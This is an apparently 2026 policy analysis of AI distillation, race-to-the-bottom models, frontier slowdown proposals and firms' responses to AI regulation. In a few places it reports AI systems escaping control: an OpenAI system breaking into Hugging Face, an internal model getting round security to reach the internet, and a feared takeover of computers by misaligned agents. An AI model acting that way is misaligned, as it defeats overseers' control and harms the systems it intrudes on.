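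A leader's success shows followers where to spend their money. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had trained the model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models, so R1 may also have involved copying. Lambert recalls a Moonshot engineer explaining that costs are lower for a company that only wants to catch up. A rule that delays a launch can delay what followers learn from it, but only until the launch.

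There is little public evidence about staff moves. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Matt O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026), but an American degree doesn't provide inside knowledge of a leading company. California, where most of the leading companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A rule could more easily limit how many employees see a company's most valuable secrets than stop them from leaving.

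Rules on leaders can do the most about theft. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stolen weights would help a follower more than most trade secrets would. The EU's security duties and California's required security plans address this risk directly, and they work even if followers obey no rules.

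Governments could also stop leaders from publishing weights, but Chinese developers would lose little because their own open-weight models are already better. Some American developers now learn from Chinese models instead. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of the American startup Thinking Machines, which could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi when developing its model Inkling. If leaders stopped publishing weights, smaller Western developers would have even more reason to learn from Chinese models.

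### Which abilities copy well, and how to measure the share

Distillation probably works best for skills that a model displays in its answers, such as coding, using tools and setting out a solution step by step. Anthropic says the three campaigns concentrated on these. Distillation works less well for skills that need long practice through reinforcement learning, and for those that leaders' filters block, such as building exploits. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This may be because some skills are easier to copy or, as CNAS acknowledges, because Chinese developers put their limited resources into commercially useful skills.

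A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. Lambert and Brand say the best public fine-tuning set for reasoning comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and that researchers have struggled to improve on it by using stronger teachers. A student can also overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus well.

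The most reliable way to measure distillation's contribution would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. But no outsider has a Chinese developer's base model and data, and CNAS estimates that a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments would be affordable, but their results might not apply to the largest models.

Better defences against distillation could provide a natural experiment. Suppose that after American companies tightened access, the average lag rose from four months to seven among developers that had relied on distillation, and from four to five among those that had not. If nothing else affected the groups differently, losing distillation would have added about two months to the lag. The autumn of 2026 might have provided such a comparison, but new American controls on overseas chip access took effect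 on November 19, so a slowdown after that date could result from either the controls or the loss of distillation. Developers that train on Chinese chips, as Meituan says it did for a recent LongCat model, would help to separate the two effects, because the controls should affect them much less.

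## Would slower leaders be overtaken?

A follower overtakes a slower leader only if the slowdown lasts longer than the lead and the follower can advance without a leader to copy. In models of technology races, a narrow lead may also push everyone to cut corners, even if nobody is overtaken. The question became a public dispute in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

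### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

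Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, differences in ability are small and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

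ε × s × e / μ = ε / 2, so s = μ / (2e).

With μ and e both at 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams the safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so five teams would face an 80% chance. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
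|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the risk when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. When the importance of ability (μ) is 5 and hostility (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

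The risk is lowest when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. This result may not be robust. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

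### What a rule on the leader does in the model

The case in which all teams know one another's capabilities is the closest to today's industry, where developers can compare models on public tests. In this case the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2, and winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to undercut the leader. With twice the lead and the same e, the leader's safety level would double.

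The assumptions Armstrong and colleagues make can be extended to a rule that binds only one team, a case they don't consider. If a law made this leader take full precautions, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader would be overtaken, but the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20% because the follower would no longer need to take such large risks to win.

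If a third team is only 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other once the law has taken the leader out of contention. The winner's safety level is then 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. In this model, a rule on the leader backfires when several closely matched followers aren't covered by it. Several Chinese developers are in roughly that position, although they are also subject to their own government's rules.

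### Help the leader or the laggard?

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. For a developer that spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety,

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

where p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β how quickly results grow with it. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.

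The effect of cheaper computing depends on θ. If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). They fall by about 16% if θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5. With identical developers, raising the price of compute for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

In the model, a government or cloud company can also charge developers different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, since its rivals can't compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. If the safety tax is fairly high, helping a developer that is already better at producing performance is safer than helping the laggard, because a narrower gap makes both neglect safety. If the safety tax is very high, it is best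 to help neither. When safety and performance hardly conflict, helping the laggard can be better.

These results suggest caution about rules that only raise the leaders' costs, since such rules narrow the gap. In the model, every developer chooses its own safety level, and the danger of a narrow gap is that the leader will choose a lower one. But a law that sets a minimum safety level prevents the leader from going below it, though an exempt follower still can.

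### The assumptions behind these results

Both models assume that one developer wins everything. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject this assumption for the competition between the United States and China, which they argue isn't a race at all. If second place is still valuable, a developer gains less by taking risks to come first. Commercial AI looks closer to this case so far, because several companies sell similar models at the same time. The winner-takes-all assumption might fit better if a system could quickly build much better versions of itself.

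The models also leave out time and learning. Capabilities in the first model are fixed, so followers can't catch up by copying the leader, and no developer in either model can become more careful after seeing a rival's accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper only the winner can cause a disaster, which excludes availability risk. Jensen and colleagues consider both that case and the case where other developers can cause one too, and some of their advice differs between the two. They tested their claims by computer at many parameter settings instead of proving them.

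Safety work sometimes makes a product better, too. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. A bank may likewise prefer an AI agent that reliably follows instructions, which would give developers a commercial reason to take precautions. The race models can show how competition could undermine safety, but they can't predict by how much.

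### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead can be treated as a supply of months that delays use up. If a leader is six months ahead and stops for a two-month safety test, it is then four months ahead. A permanent slowdown uses up more of the lead than it may seem to. A leader that works at 75% of its normal pace makes only 18 months of progress in 24 months, which uses up a six-month lead.

This assumes that followers keep their normal pace, but they may depend on the leader. Let v be the leader's pace as a share of normal, t the length of the slowdown in months, and k the share of followers' progress that they copy from the leader. The copied part slows with the leader and the rest doesn't, so

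months lost = (1 − k) × (1 − v) × t.

The table assumes that the leading developers start six months ahead. If they work at 75% of their normal pace for 24 months and followers copy nothing from them, that lead shrinks by six months, to zero. If followers get half of their progress by copying the leaders, it shrinks by only three months.

| Slowdown | Lead left if followers copy nothing | Lead left if they copy half |
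|---|---|---|
| Two-month stop | 4 months | 5 months |
| 90% pace for 24 months | 3.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 75% pace for 24 months | None | 3 months |
| 50% pace for 24 months | Overtaken after 12 months | None |

The value of k is unknown, as the disagreement over distillation shows. It also can't stay constant forever, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy from the leader and needs its own research to go further. Followers that depend heavily on copying are therefore more likely to catch up than to overtake.

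Six months is also a generous estimate of the initial lead. Measured lags for open-weight models in 2026 were mostly between two and seven months. If the lead were three months and followers copied nothing, they would take a year to catch up with a leader moving at 75% pace.

How much a rule shrinks a developer's lead depends on what it delays. A two-month test before release delays sales, but the developer can continue its research in the meantime, so its private lead need not shrink. A two-month stop in training would set the developer back much more. Most duties in the American state laws concern plans, reports and audits, which take up staff time but do not stop training or research. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1% to 2% in the race, in which it has a tenfold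 advantage in compute. If a rule slowed leaders by 2%, a six-month lead would take 25 years to disappear.

A law that slows all the leaders equally leaves their order unchanged. It reduces only the lead they share over developers the law doesn't cover. A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken by its nearest rival, which may be only weeks behind.

### Promises that depend on competitors

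The leading companies have written this worry into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

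Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions promised to stop training a more capable model if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. The new version commits Anthropic to delaying development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A rival can therefore weaken the commitment by catching up, even if it does nothing reckless.

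These clauses make some sense for a single company, because its restraint achieves less if a careless rival offers the same capability. But when several companies adopt them, the least careful frontier developer can lower the standard for the others, which is the race to the bottom in the models. California's SB 53 may not prevent this, since companies write their own frameworks and can include such a clause. A law that set its own minimum standard would stop the leaders from going below it.

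### Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier

By the summer of 2026, many employees of frontier AI companies wanted a way for the companies to slow down together. In July, over 1,300 of them signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed the letter and found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research. It was less sure how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be, but thought some preparation was justified.

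Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's experimental system had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet.

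He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are far more useful to study, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His September essay proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
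2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

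Anthropic also slowed some of its own work, postponing the start of pre-training for its next models from November to January and pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead.

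Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The report attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The difference may have a large effect on research progress. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days, and each model lets its researchers work 20% faster than the last. Waiting 14 days would reduce the company's research progress by about 2%, and waiting 90 days would reduce it by about 12.5%.

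### Who supports it, and why others object

The heads of several competing companies agreed with at least part of the September essay. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke in favour of some slowdown or oversight. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security and gained internet access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on November 30, which proposed shared safety standards and limits, to be revised over time, on how intelligent AI systems may become.

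President Trump called the campaign for an AI slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, adds that European governments also refused to consider a halt. Chinese state media, by contrast, described the plan as an American attempt to contain China.

Trump's objection has some force. If the leaders took an extra year to reach a dangerous level of AI and followers didn't slow down, the leaders would lose a year of their lead, which is more than nearly every lag researchers measured in 2026. Even if half of the followers' progress came from copying the leaders, the leaders would lose about six months. A slowdown as long as Amodei hopes for would therefore put the American lead at risk unless something also slowed Chinese developers.

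Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers too. He argued that the democracies should slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He predicted that such measures, done well, would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. If they slowed Chinese developers by as much as the leaders slowed themselves, the lead would survive. The plan therefore depends on how well the American government can enforce these measures abroad, or on an agreement with China.

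Asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back also makes an agreement harder to reach. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called Amodei's argument contradictory for this reason in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but he is right that the two aims are in tension.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hurt its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has argued for export controls in its own name. A common speed limit would make it harder for other companies to overtake it. The company listed its shares in November 2026, so its investors care about both its lead and its release dates. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own if they really thought their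 models were dangerous. He added that giving up some performance for reliability would be good business.

Anthropic's delays answer part of this criticism, since the company loses time while its competitors remain free to continue. But they don't show that it would accept a rule that made it lose its lead. Sacks also overlooks that a company can sincerely want all developers to slow down together and still be unwilling to slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it.

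Others think the proposal is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the export-control bills that Amodei backs and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects to its strategy of staying ahead so that competitors will copy its good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for insisting on first place.

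Congress had passed none of this by early December. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, will control both houses from January. But in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that any bill they pass could meet resistance from the White House.

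## Do firms move or restructure to avoid AI rules?

No leading AI developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters to escape an AI safety law, although OpenAI and others have warned that companies might. But developers have delayed or withheld products in Europe, mostly because of data protection law. In other industries, some firms have stayed just below legal thresholds, and business has shifted to competitors that face lighter rules.

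### Five ways out

A company can try to avoid a rule by moving its headquarters, training its models elsewhere, keeping a product out of a market, staying below a threshold, or splitting into smaller companies. Which of these works depends on whether the rule applies to companies based in a territory or to companies that offer products there.

| Way out | Rule on companies based in the territory | Rule on companies that supply the territory |
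|---|---|---|
| Move headquarters | Works | Doesn't work |
| Train models elsewhere | Usually doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Withhold the product | Doesn't work | Usually works, but the company loses the sales |
| Stay below a threshold | Works if the rule has one | Works if the rule has one |
| Split the company | Works unless the rule counts affiliates together | Works unless the rule counts affiliates together |

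The EU's AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. California's SB 53 also defines the developers it covers by what they have trained and earned, not by where they are based. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would apply to any business offering services to Californians (Fortune, 2024).

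Even withholding a model from the market may not fully exempt a company from the rules. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face mainly involved a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the AI Act.

Splitting a company to avoid SB 53 is difficult because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. Two independent companies might still divide the work. If one trained a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other added 2 × 10^25 of further training, the finished model would have taken more than 10^26, but neither company would have used that much itself. This would be a large sacrifice to avoid some reports, because the first company would have to hand its most valuable asset to a business it didn't control.

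### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it stayed.

A similar argument followed over SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted a congresswoman's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI didn't say that it would leave. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, Wiener pointed out that people had also predicted an exodus over California's privacy law, and that it never came.

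OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, but the most specific report of a possible move concerned its conversion to a for-profit business. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* describes talks about leaving if the state obstructed the conversion. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. In October 2025 California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the conversion, and OpenAI promised in return to stay in the state, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). States value a company's presence, so talk of leaving can help the company in negotiations even if it would rather stay.

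Technology companies sometimes move. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, but he blamed a state law about transgender pupils, and a month later he supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

### Delays and refusals in Europe

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, has published the best evidence on withheld products. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

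The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, and GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 of them. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, singled out the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The researchers worked from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame regulators, so 56 may be too high. Britain has broadly similar data protection law but fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

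The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. This is only weakly reassuring, because the act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. But delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans, since US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and the restricted Mythos.

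Apple has also blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for product delays in Europe. It delayed three AI features in 2024, DW reports, and in June 2026 it announced a delay to its new Siri, according to Markeviciute (2026). Neither case involved safety rules for frontier models, but both show that a large company will withhold products from European customers for a while if it dislikes the rules.

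Using a licence to withhold an open-weight model from a market reduces the developer's legal exposure there, but not the risk from the model being available. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, published in 2024, gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. That kept law-abiding European businesses from building on the models, but anyone willing to ignore the licence could still get a copy.

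Firms can also stay in the market and reject part of the regulator's programme. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign and that its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google signed the whole code, though Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the code and the act could slow AI deployment in Europe. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show its compliance in some other way.

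Some companies also fail to comply with the law. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that 20 of the public training-data summaries the act requires were still missing when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If regulators tolerate such gaps, a company gains little by leaving.

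### California since January 2026

No leading developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model from California since SB 53 took effect. The first dispute was about compliance. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Fortune, 2026).

In August OpenAI asked California to make its AI law stricter by requiring stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing. The break-in at Hugging Face had not triggered any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

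OpenAI asked California for more regulation, which a company preparing to leave the state would be unlikely to do. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive. It had already tightened its own security, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a stricter law would impose expense and delays on its competitors too. Kimura adds that the protections may still be necessary.

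### Bunching, shadow banks and pollution

Firms in other industries have had decades to respond to uneven rules, and economists have measured their responses. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that, between 1995 and 2007, unusually many French firms had just under 50 employees and unusually few had just over. Using a model fitted to this pattern, they estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the cost to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP when wages could not fully adjust, because productive firms stayed too small.

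Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found evidence that French firms near the threshold under-reported their size. AI developers could understate their training compute at least as easily, because outsiders often have to estimate it.

Similar bunching in AI would appear as a cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate puts DeepSeek V4-Pro just under the European threshold, by 3%, but that difference is smaller than the likely error in the estimate, and DeepSeek's shortage of advanced chips could explain the figure equally well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions the worry that companies will stay under SB 53's compute threshold or arrange their business to stay under its revenue threshold.

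The $500 million revenue threshold probably has little effect on fast-growing developers. If full compliance cost $5 million a year and a company kept half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it would gain from staying under the threshold only if it would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million. A company that expects to double its revenue would grow past that range rather than hold back.

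Mortgage lending after the 2008 financial crisis is a closer parallel to the worry about followers, because business shifted to other lenders without any bank relocating. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) studies American "shadow banks", lenders that take no deposits and face lighter rules. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The paper compares areas where local banks were more and less exposed to four increases in regulation, such as higher capital requirements. Banks lent less where the new burdens were heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In a model based on these data, regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and better technology for about 30%.

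Something similar happened on a small scale when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model because American models refused to analyse malicious code. However, AI models differ in ability, and customers who need the best one can't get it from a follower. As long as followers lag, a smaller share of business should therefore shift in AI than in mortgages, which are much the same from any lender.

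Studies of pollution rules find modest shifts of industry abroad. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the change in net imports attributed to regulation equalled about 10% of the growth in trade. Rema Hanna (2010) compared American multinationals that the Clean Air Act affected to different degrees between 1966 and 1999. The act led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%.

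Pollution control is a small share of most industries' costs, which partly explains why the effect isn't larger. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) also found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs tend to be the least able to move, because they depend on heavy plant or need to be near their customers.

### What would make an AI company move?

AI developers have expensive fixed assets, but these don't tie a headquarters to one place. A company can rent data centres in several states or countries, send a finished model anywhere over the internet, and serve customers from abroad. OpenAI already uses a huge data centre in Abilene, Texas, for reasons such as land and power, but training there doesn't exempt its models from SB 53. This flexibility matters much more for rules on access to chips, because companies can get round those rules by renting computers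 abroad.

People are harder to move. OpenAI wrote in its letter against SB 1047 that many of the industry's leading developers and researchers live and work in California. It meant this as a warning about what the state could lose, but it also gives companies a reason to stay, since a company that left would risk losing staff to rivals that stayed.

Complying with the current state laws also costs little for a company of that size. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin, and the legislature had cut it from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A binding speed limit that delayed training by several months would cost more, so evidence from 2026 is a poor guide to how companies would respond to one. Moving headquarters still wouldn't exempt a company if the limit covered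 everyone who sold in the United States.

### When strict markets export their rules

Strict rules in one place can also raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, carmakers built cars to meet them because the market was too large to lose, and other states copied the limits. Anu Bradford, a law professor, calls the same pattern in the EU the "Brussels effect". She describes it as de facto when companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide and de jure when other governments copy them.

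A company's choice depends on four amounts. Let V be its profit from the strict market before compliance, c the cost of complying there, L the loss from applying the same standard everywhere else, and d the cost of keeping two versions. The company stays in the market if

V > c + min(L, d)

and, if it stays, it applies the strict standard everywhere when L < d. Suppose V is 100, c is 20 and d is 10. With L at 5, the company adopts one strict standard worldwide. With L at 30, it makes a separate version for the strict market. If V were only 25, it would withdraw in the second case, because staying would cost 30.

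Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect: a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, the political will to make them strict, a target that can't move away, and a product that is costly to divide between markets. AI meets the first because the EU has about 450 million people, and the fourth because the EU's consumers aren't going to leave. Enforcement is less certain, as the missing training-data summaries suggest.

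Whether a developer can limit its compliance to one country depends on the duty. It can easily switch off a feature or add a filter for users in one place. According to GovAI, Claude 3 Opus was delayed by 71 days in the EU, but only in the web app, and software developers there had access from the first day. But a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, and it can't protect the same weights from theft for one country only. Frontier safety duties mostly concern the model or the whole company, so they should spread to other countries more readily than rules about consumer features. Brookings similarly thinks companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different US states.

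Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively reached a similar conclusion in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They thought both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act, especially for large American companies whose systems the act classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. They were writing about a draft of the act, before ChatGPT's release and before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models.

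The de jure effect has already occurred between American states. California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

Access to a large market gives regulators the least leverage over the developers the objection is about. A follower that gives its weights away and earns most of its money at home gains little from operating in Europe or California, so even a modest compliance cost could lead it to stay out, though people there could still download its model.

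## Can one government reach foreign and open-weight developers?

A government can compel a company that needs something within its territory, such as customers, chips or a bank account. It has little power over a foreign developer that gives its model away, and none over copies that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 an American order took two of Anthropic's closed models offline worldwide but did not affect their open-weight rivals.

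| Point of control | Legal basis | Who has to comply | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Market rules such as the EU's AI Act and SB 53 | Developers that offer models there | A firm with no sales or property there can ignore a fine |
| Chips | American export licences | Chipmakers and their customers | Smuggling, Chinese-made chips |
| Rented computing | New export controls, pending bills | Data-centre operators | Hidden customers, operators outside American control |
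| Hosting sites and clouds | Sanctions or liability, both only proposed | Platforms that distribute or run models | Foreign sites, file sharing, private servers |
| Business users | Purchasing rules, industry regulation | Companies and public bodies | Unlabelled Chinese models inside other products |
| Published file | None that works on existing copies | Nobody | Anyone can copy it |

### Europe's hold on foreign developers

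A foreign developer that offers models in the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps the required documents and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Most Chinese open-weight models with usable compute estimates fall below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, so their developers may not need to appoint a representative.

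According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access. The Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the split between 27 national authorities that slowed GDPR enforcement, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

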